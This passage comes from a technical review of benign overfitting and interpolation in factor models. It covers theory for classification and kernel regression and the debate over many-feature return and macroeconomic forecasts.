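Finally, β must be bounded, because the measurement error grows with its square, and it must not be too large relative to the response noise. If σ² were 0.01 in the running example with 16,000 features, the bias term in the upper bounds for PCR and the interpolator would still be about 0.025, but the lower bound would be only about 0.0009. The general upper bounds could not then show that PCR or the interpolator is optimal, even though the sharper calculation for Gaussian data gives the interpolator a much smaller bias.

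### Classification with hidden factors

Bing and Wegkamp proved their lower bound for a related problem, in which the response is a label, 0 or 1. The hidden factors are Gaussian within each class, with different means but the same covariance. The separation Δ is the distance between the two means in units of the within-class standard deviation. Excess risk here is the probability of a wrong label minus that of the best classifier that uses the factors.

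For two equally common classes and a fixed Δ, the worst-case excess risk of any classifier is at least of order

K/n + Δ²/ξ + (Δ²/ξ) · p/(nξ),

with ξ computed within each class. The first term is the price of learning the boundary even if the factors are visible. The second comes from seeing X instead of Z, and the third from having to estimate the space that the loadings span. To prove the third, Bing and Wegkamp construct many loading matrices that are hard to tell apart from the data. Their theorem assumes that p/(nξ) is small, so the third term is smaller than the second and the rate is effectively K/n + 1/ξ.

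These terms resemble squared errors in regression because a classifier assigns labels by comparing a score with a threshold. An error of size t in the score changes the label only for observations within about t of the threshold, which are a share of about t of the total. Both labels are nearly equally likely there, so each change raises the probability of misclassifying that observation by only about t. The overall error probability therefore rises by an amount of order t².

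If the classes are far apart, few observations lie near the threshold, and the lower bound shrinks roughly like exp(−Δ²/8). A classifier based on principal components matches this bound up to logarithmic factors, although the proof sometimes requires estimating the components on separate data.

Bing and Wegkamp (2022), in *Interpolating Discriminant Functions in High-Dimensional Gaussian Latent Mixtures*, then asked whether the minimum-norm interpolator could do the same job. They fit the 0/1 labels exactly, use X'θ̂ as the score, where θ̂ is the interpolator, and add an intercept that sets the threshold. The interpolator learns the direction of the best boundary well. With p much larger than n, n much larger than K, evenly spread feature noise and K signal eigenvalues of similar size, the squared error of the score is, up to one more factor of log n, at most of order

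K log n/n + n/p + (p/(nξ))² + 1/ξ.

The n/p term appears again. The term (p/(nξ))² corresponds to the regression bias, which contained p/(nξ) unsquared in the theorem of Bunea and colleagues. The squared term agrees better with the small bias that the ridge approximation gave for the running example.

If ξ is also at least of order (p/n)√(n/K), the excess risk of the corrected classifier described below is at most of order

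(K/n) log² n + (n/p) log n.

This bound matches the minimax rate up to logarithms once p is at least of order n²/K. The requirement on ξ is mild. With 400 observations, ten factors and 16,000 features, the theorem requires ξ of about 250, ignoring constants, whereas much of the older factor literature assumes ξ of order p. The logarithms are a more serious limitation. In the same example, (K/n) log² n is 0.9, so the theorem describes a rate but gives no useful guarantee at that sample size.

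### The intercept and the coding of the labels

The usual formula for the intercept fails after an exact fit. It starts with the negative of the midpoint between the two classes' average training scores, then adjusts for unequal class sizes by an amount proportional to 1 minus the difference between those averages. An exact fit gives every training observation a score equal to its label, so the averages are 0 and 1, the adjustment is zero, and the intercept is always −1/2. Choosing the intercept to minimise training errors doesn't help, since any value above −1 and up to 0 gives no errors.

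Suppose 20 percent of observations have label 1, Δ is 2, and the interpolator has learned the direction perfectly. Bing and Wegkamp's formulas then give a correct intercept of about −0.25 and the following error rates.

| Rule | Wrong labels on new data |
|---|---|
| Correct intercept | 11% |
| Intercept of −1/2 | 17% |
| No intercept | 29% |
| Always predict label 0 | 20% |

Several earlier papers on interpolating classifiers omitted the intercept, which is right when the classes are equally common because the correct intercept is then zero. Here the classes are not equally common, and a classifier without an intercept does worse than one that ignores the features.

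Computing the average scores on a hold-out sample that was not used in the fit fixes this. Those scores behave like scores on new data, so the usual formula works again. If the hold-out sample is at least comparable in size to the training sample, the classifier achieves the rate above and is minimax-optimal, up to logarithmic factors, in many over-parameterised settings.

The corrected classifier may mislabel some of its training data, depending on how the analyst codes the labels. With 0/1 coding and the larger class coded as 0, the correct intercept is between −1/2 and 0, and the classifier labels all the training data correctly. If the larger class is coded as 1, the intercept is positive, and every training observation from the smaller class gets a score just above the threshold. In the example, the classifier would then mislabel that entire class, 20 percent of the training data, although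 the best boundary for new data would stay the same. With labels coded as −1 and 1, it always labels the training data correctly.

Bing and Wegkamp conclude that interpolation is "a rather arbitrary property" of these classifiers. Their result is good evidence that a classifier can fit the numerical labels exactly and still predict optimally, but it gives little reason to think that zero classification error in training helps it do so.

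### Nonlinear regression on estimated factors

The response may also depend on the factors through an unknown, possibly nonlinear function, y = f(Z) + ε. Bing, He and Wang (2025), in *Kernel Ridge Regression with Predicted Feature Inputs*, study a method that estimates the factors by principal components from a separate sample and then runs kernel ridge regression on the estimates. Kernel ridge regression fits a function instead of a list of coefficients, with a penalty λ on the function's complexity. The analyst defines complexity by choosing a kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs.

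For a fixed number of strong factors, and a kernel flexible enough to represent f, the excess risk is at most of order

δ_n + 1/p.

The term δ_n is the error from learning the curve, and 1/p comes from estimating the factors. If f has s derivatives, in a suitable sense, δ_n is of order n^(−2s/(2s+K)), which depends on the number of factors but not on the number of features. With two factors, two derivatives and 1,000 observations, this rate is about 0.01, and 1/p is that small with only 100 features.

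Their lower bound has the same two terms, so the method is rate-optimal. The proof follows the two steps used above for linear regression. With noiseless features, the problem is at least as hard as learning f from observed factors, and Fano's inequality gives the δ_n term. With f known, the noise in the new observation's features still adds error of order 1/p. Bing and colleagues note that the argument also covers kernels whose function spaces include all linear functions. For purely linear functions, though, a condition in the theorem requires at least 89 factors, so the argument based on Mourtada is more useful when K is small.

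Neural networks can take the place of the kernel method. As Bing and colleagues report, Fan and Gu (2024) proved minimax-optimal bounds for networks that take the leading principal components as inputs. Their result covers functions built up in layers from simpler smooth functions. If γ measures the smoothness of those pieces, the rate is

(log n/n)^(2γ/(2γ+1)) + log(p)/n + 1/p.

(The 2025 paper prints the first exponent with a minus sign, presumably a misprint, since that term would then grow with n.)

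The classification theorem is the closest counterpart for an interpolating method, and its score is linear in the features. The kernel theorem doesn't extend to exact fits because its λ is proportional to the error bound and so is always positive, while an exact fit requires λ to go to zero.

The result also may not carry over, because reducing thousands of features to two estimated factors removes the weak directions that absorb the noise in the linear case. The kernel would have to provide such directions itself, and in the example with two factors and two derivatives its eigenvalues fall like 1/j². In the linear theory of Bartlett and colleagues, the excess risk from fitting noise does not shrink as n grows when eigenvalues decay at that rate. Their theorem does not cover kernel features in general, though, so it does not rule out a good interpolating version.

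## 2021 to 2026: the dispute over many-feature forecasts in finance and economics

Monthly and quarterly data give forecasters few observations and many related series, so over-parameterised regression could be especially useful to them. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) tested it on the US stock market in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*. They started with 15 standard predictors of the market's monthly excess return (its return minus that of cash), such as the dividend-price ratio and the previous month's return. They turned these into as many as 12,000 features, each the sine or cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the 15, and fit the coefficients on windows as short as 12 months. At those extremes, n/p is 0.001. Some fits used a ridge penalty, and those without one were minimum-norm interpolators.

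The forecast determined how much the strategy invested in the market each month. Over 1926–2020, its annualized Sharpe ratio (average excess return divided by its standard deviation) was up to about 0.47 higher than the market's, with a t-statistic near 3. The strategy also reduced its position before 14 of the 15 recessions in the test period. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou report similar results for international equities, bonds, commodities, currencies and interest rates in *The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere*.

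Yet most of the stock-market models did worse than always predicting zero when judged by squared error, the standard used so far.

### The theoretical case for more features

A forecast can be profitable despite a large squared error because the Sharpe ratio does not depend on the forecast's scale. Suppose 1 percent of the variance of returns is predictable, and a forecast has exactly the right pattern but is five times too large. Its squared error is 15 percent higher than that of predicting zero, but its Sharpe ratio is the same as that of the correctly scaled forecast. Kelly and colleagues therefore argue that squared error is the wrong measure of a forecast's economic value.

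Their main theoretical argument is that the true relationship between the predictors and returns is unknown and probably nonlinear, so a model with few features approximates it poorly. They prove that once p exceeds n, expected accuracy and the expected Sharpe ratio keep rising as features are added, and they advise using the largest model one can compute. The same effect appears in the examples of Belkin and colleagues, where each new feature brought in signal that had previously acted as noise.

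A ridge penalty can improve the forecasts further. If σ² = 1 and the training error is divided by n, the best penalty is (p/n)/b, where b is the sum of squared true coefficients. Without a penalty, the forecasts drift towards zero as p/n grows.

In a simple case, a model can learn very little from 12 months of data. Suppose the 12,000 features are uncorrelated with variance 1 and b is 0.05, a generous value for monthly returns. The interpolator's squared error is about 0.1 percent higher than that of predicting zero, and its annual Sharpe ratio is only about 0.005. The best penalty divides all forecasts by about 21, which corrects their scale but leaves the Sharpe ratio almost unchanged.

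If a single known predictor carried the same signal, least squares on 12 months of data would give an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4. So a gain of 0.47 is not impossible with so little data, but the signal would have to lie in very few directions. The theory of Kelly and colleagues assumes that the true coefficients have no preferred direction. In a footnote, they say that benign overfitting arises when the coefficients are concentrated on the top principal components, and they leave that case to future research. Their theorems are therefore not evidence for the n/p mechanism in the factor model.

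### Nagel's explanation of the profits

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, argues that the unpenalised 12-month strategy learns almost nothing from its training data. When p exceeds n, the interpolator's forecast is X'**X**'(**XX**')⁻¹**y**, a weighted sum of the 12 training returns. The weights depend only on the features and are larger for months whose features resemble the current month's.

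With thousands of these random features, the similarity between months t and s is close to

exp(−2‖x_t − x_s‖²),

where x_t holds the 15 original predictors. (Kelly and colleagues also rescale the features within each window, which changes this formula somewhat.) Most of the predictors move slowly, so the most similar months are usually the most recent ones. The forecast then gives recent returns positive weights, which amounts to a momentum strategy. When the predictors are volatile, even adjacent months look different and the weights shrink, so the strategy also reduces its position in turbulent times. Nagel attributes the apparent foresight about recessions to this.

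A simple rule gives the past 12 returns linearly declining weights and divides the result by the recent volatility of the predictors. Its positions closely resemble those of the 12,000-feature strategy, and it accounts for most of that strategy's abnormal returns, which supports the explanation.

In one of two tests on altered data, Nagel added a simulated component to the returns that made them tend to reverse. The regression still put positive weights on recent returns, and the strategy underperformed its benchmark. The test is harsh because no method could learn much about reversals from 12 noisy months, but that difficulty is part of his argument.

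In the other, more direct test, Nagel scrambled the predictors with a bootstrap that removed most of their predictive content but kept their persistence and the timing of their volatility. The abnormal returns barely changed. The preserved volatility timing may itself help predict returns, but the regression did not estimate that relationship from the training returns, because the weights it puts on those returns would be the same whatever the returns were.

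The kernel formula also shows why n/p is misleading here. As p grows, the similarities between months converge to fixed values, and so does the forecast. Going from 12,000 features to 24,000 therefore halves n/p but barely changes the predictions, much like copying features in the earlier example. If the 12 weights decline linearly and add up to 1, fitted noise adds 0.107σ² to the excess risk, over 100 times the 0.001σ² calculated from n/p with 12,000 features.

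Success in other asset classes doesn't settle the matter, because a mechanical momentum strategy would also do well wherever volatility-timed momentum was profitable.

### Other criticisms and the reply

Nagel summarises several other criticisms. Berk (2023) objects that the reported Sharpe ratios are averages over 1,000 random draws of the features, so no investor could have earned them by following one strategy. Buncic (2025) averaged the forecasts over the draws before measuring performance, and found that adding features no longer improved it. Kelly and Malamud reply that averaging many small models already creates a large one, so Buncic's low-p results don't really describe simple models. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Nagel's objection, because with very many features each draw gives nearly the same forecast and the method of averaging hardly matters.

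Cartea, Jin and Shi (2025) find that measurement error in the predictors can limit the benefit of complexity. Fallahgoul (2025) derives information-theoretic bounds implying that samples this short are too small to learn complex relationships.

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, a general reply, Kelly and Malamud (2025) maintain that the challenges have "little bearing" on the original theory or findings. They distinguish nominal complexity, roughly the number of parameters, from effective complexity, roughly the freedom that remains after shrinkage. They also discuss how complex models learn in small samples and extend the argument to ensembles. The distinction is useful, but it also suggests that the headline count of 12,000 features is a poor guide to how such a model behaves.

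The discussion has since moved towards the limits of learning. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) uses ridge regression with up to 20,000 random features to estimate a lower bound on a series's true predictability. This bound can be higher than the fitted model's accuracy.

Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, asks when ridge regression on random features beats a forecast of zero. Below a certain penalty, the regression cannot beat zero, however strong the signal is. Above it, a weaker signal requires a larger penalty. With strong factors, as in the running example, an unpenalised fit easily beats zero, but monthly returns are much harder to predict. Laguerre notes that the predictable share of their variance rarely exceeds 5 percent, far below the 50 percent the interpolator needs to beat zero when the features are uncorrelated.

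Laguerre also allows the relationship between predictors and returns to change after training. The signal must then be stronger for ridge to outperform. If the signal weakens out of sample, this distorts the relative error, and the distortion grows with the number of random features. Extra features could therefore make financial forecasts worse even where they would improve forecasts with stable data.

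### Forecasts with columns of random numbers

Liao, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization*, study the latent factor model. For a fixed number of factors, their bound on the variance is of order 1/n + n/p. They add columns of independent random numbers because economic data sets rarely have enough real series to make n/p small. They then fit the minimum-norm interpolator, drop the coefficients on the random columns before forecasting, and average the forecasts over 50 draws of those columns.

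They applied this to three problems. For US inflation, they forecast the monthly change in the inflation rate from 102 FRED-MD series, using 120-month windows. For economic growth, they used 60 characteristics of 90 countries. They trained on half the countries, tested on the other half, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. For the US equity premium, they used 15 predictors and 20-year windows, with forecasts for 1960–2024. They chose the number of random columns by cross-validation.

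The table gives squared errors for inflation and growth. For the equity premium it gives out-of-sample R², which is positive if the forecast beats the historical average.

| Forecast | n | Real predictors | Noise columns | With noise columns | Ridge | LASSO | PCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, error | 120 | 102 | 424 | 0.982 | 1.102 | 1.103 | 1.122 |
| Growth, error | 45 | 60 | 336 | 0.940 | 1.193 | 1.262 | 1.073 |
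| Equity premium, annual R² | 20 | 15 | 985 | 1.81% | −11.92% | −14.49% | −173% |
| Equity premium, quarterly R² | 80 | 15 | 3,985 | 1.08% | −2.29% | −4.55% | −35.5% |
| Equity premium, monthly R² | 240 | 15 | 11,985 | 0.37% | −1.59% | −0.46% | −8.8% |

Forecasts that include the noise columns have lower error in every comparison, and the improvement over the plain interpolator is even larger. Once there are enough columns, adding thousands more hardly changes the inflation error. With only the 60 real predictors, the growth error is 20.24 in the paper's introduction but about 14 in its later discussion.

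The large advantage over ridge regression is surprising, because noise columns act as a ridge penalty. Standard random-matrix formulas imply that averaging forecasts over many draws of m noise columns with variance 1 gives nearly the same forecast as ordinary ridge regression with a single penalty between m − n and m. For the inflation forecasts, this penalty is between 304 and 424. Ridge regression with the right penalty should therefore do about as well as the noise columns.

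The simulations by Liao and colleagues are consistent with this. With 100 observations and four equally strong factors, adding noise columns gave errors of 2.15 for 200 predictors and 2.40 for 300, compared with 2.17 and 2.41 for cross-validated ridge. The gap was larger when the factors differed in strength, with errors of 2.85 and 3.32 for noise columns and 2.93 and 3.41 for ridge. Liao and colleagues attribute the gap to the noise columns shrinking strong factors less, which they say a single ridge penalty cannot reproduce. But ridge also shrinks strong directions less, and the random-matrix formulas allow only a small difference after averaging.

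The choice of penalty is a more likely explanation. Five-fold cross-validation set the ridge penalty, while data from before 1960 set the number of noise columns in the equity forecasts. For the annual forecasts, 985 noise columns act as a very large ridge penalty. If the predictors are scaled to variance 1, that penalty keeps at most about 24 percent of the coefficient in any direction. The forecasts then vary little from year to year, which is sensible when the signal is so weak. Running ridge with the equivalent penalties on the same windows would show whether the noise columns contribute anything beyond the penalty.

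The comparison with PCR has a similar problem. For the annual equity premium, the selection rule chose ten components, the maximum allowed, with only 20 observations. Even if those components were the true factors, least squares would have an expected excess risk of 10σ²/9, enough to produce an R² of roughly −110 percent. The result shows that this selection rule fails in tiny samples, but PCR with one or two components might do much better.

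Liao and colleagues also give a case in which adding features cannot help. When the minimum-norm solution is used to forecast a series of length T from its own last p values, the forecast with p lags is identical to the forecast with T − p lags. With 100 observations, for example, 80 lags give the same forecast as 20. Each extra lag removes one training observation, so the training feature matrix for 80 lags has 20 rows and 80 columns, and is the transpose of the matrix for 20 lags. The training responses in one problem are the new observation's features in the other, so the two formulas give the same number.

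### Synthetic copies of economic series

Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo (2026), in *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting*, examined whether US economic data meet the conditions of Bartlett and colleagues. A factor structure satisfies two of them almost automatically, since a few directions dominate the covariance. The remaining condition requires n/R_k to be small, and the data are far from meeting it. With about 120 series and a 120-month window, n/R_k is above 1 even if the feature noise has the same variance in every direction. In practice it is larger, because the noise has much more variance in some directions than in others.

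To get more features, they estimate the factors and create synthetic copies of the data set that keep the estimated factor part of each series but have new noise. With 122 real series and 399 training months, this produced a clear double descent curve for inflation, personal income, industrial production and unemployment. But the second descent comes from the synthetic columns, so it doesn't show that collecting more real series would help.

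Carriero and colleagues prove that with infinitely many copies, the interpolator becomes a kernel ridge regression whose penalty is the total variance of the feature noise. The kernel is an inner product of estimated factors, so the forecast is linear in them. The method is therefore principal component regression with a ridge penalty on the components it keeps.

They compared this limiting method with the unpenalised factor forecasts of Stock and Watson. Both included the latest value of the target. On monthly data, with 120-month windows, the penalised version had a lower error for 92 percent of the series one month ahead and 99 percent twelve months ahead, but the average gain in root-mean-square error one month ahead was only 1 percent. On quarterly data, with about 240 series and 40-quarter windows, it had a lower error for 96 percent of the series one quarter ahead, with an average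 gain of 5 percent, but only 9 percent of those improvements were statistically significant.

The size of the penalty helps explain the difference. Suppose the factors account for half of the total variance. In the monthly windows, the method keeps 97 percent of the coefficient on a factor that explains 16 percent of the variance, and 83 percent for a factor that explains 2 percent. In the quarterly windows, it keeps 93 and 62 percent for the same two factors. The quarterly windows are shorter, so least squares on many estimated factors needs more shrinkage, and the method applies more.

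These results are good evidence for adding a penalty to PCR but little evidence for or against interpolation, because the forecast comparison includes neither the plain interpolator nor ridge regression on all the series.

The quarterly data could still be used to test the n/p term directly. With 40 quarters, 240 series and eight factors, p exceeds n²/K, which is 200. If the feature noise were evenly spread, n/p would be 0.17 and K/n would be 0.2. A forecaster could fit the plain interpolator to random subsets of the real series, from 60 to all 240, and compare it with PCR and well-tuned ridge on the same windows.
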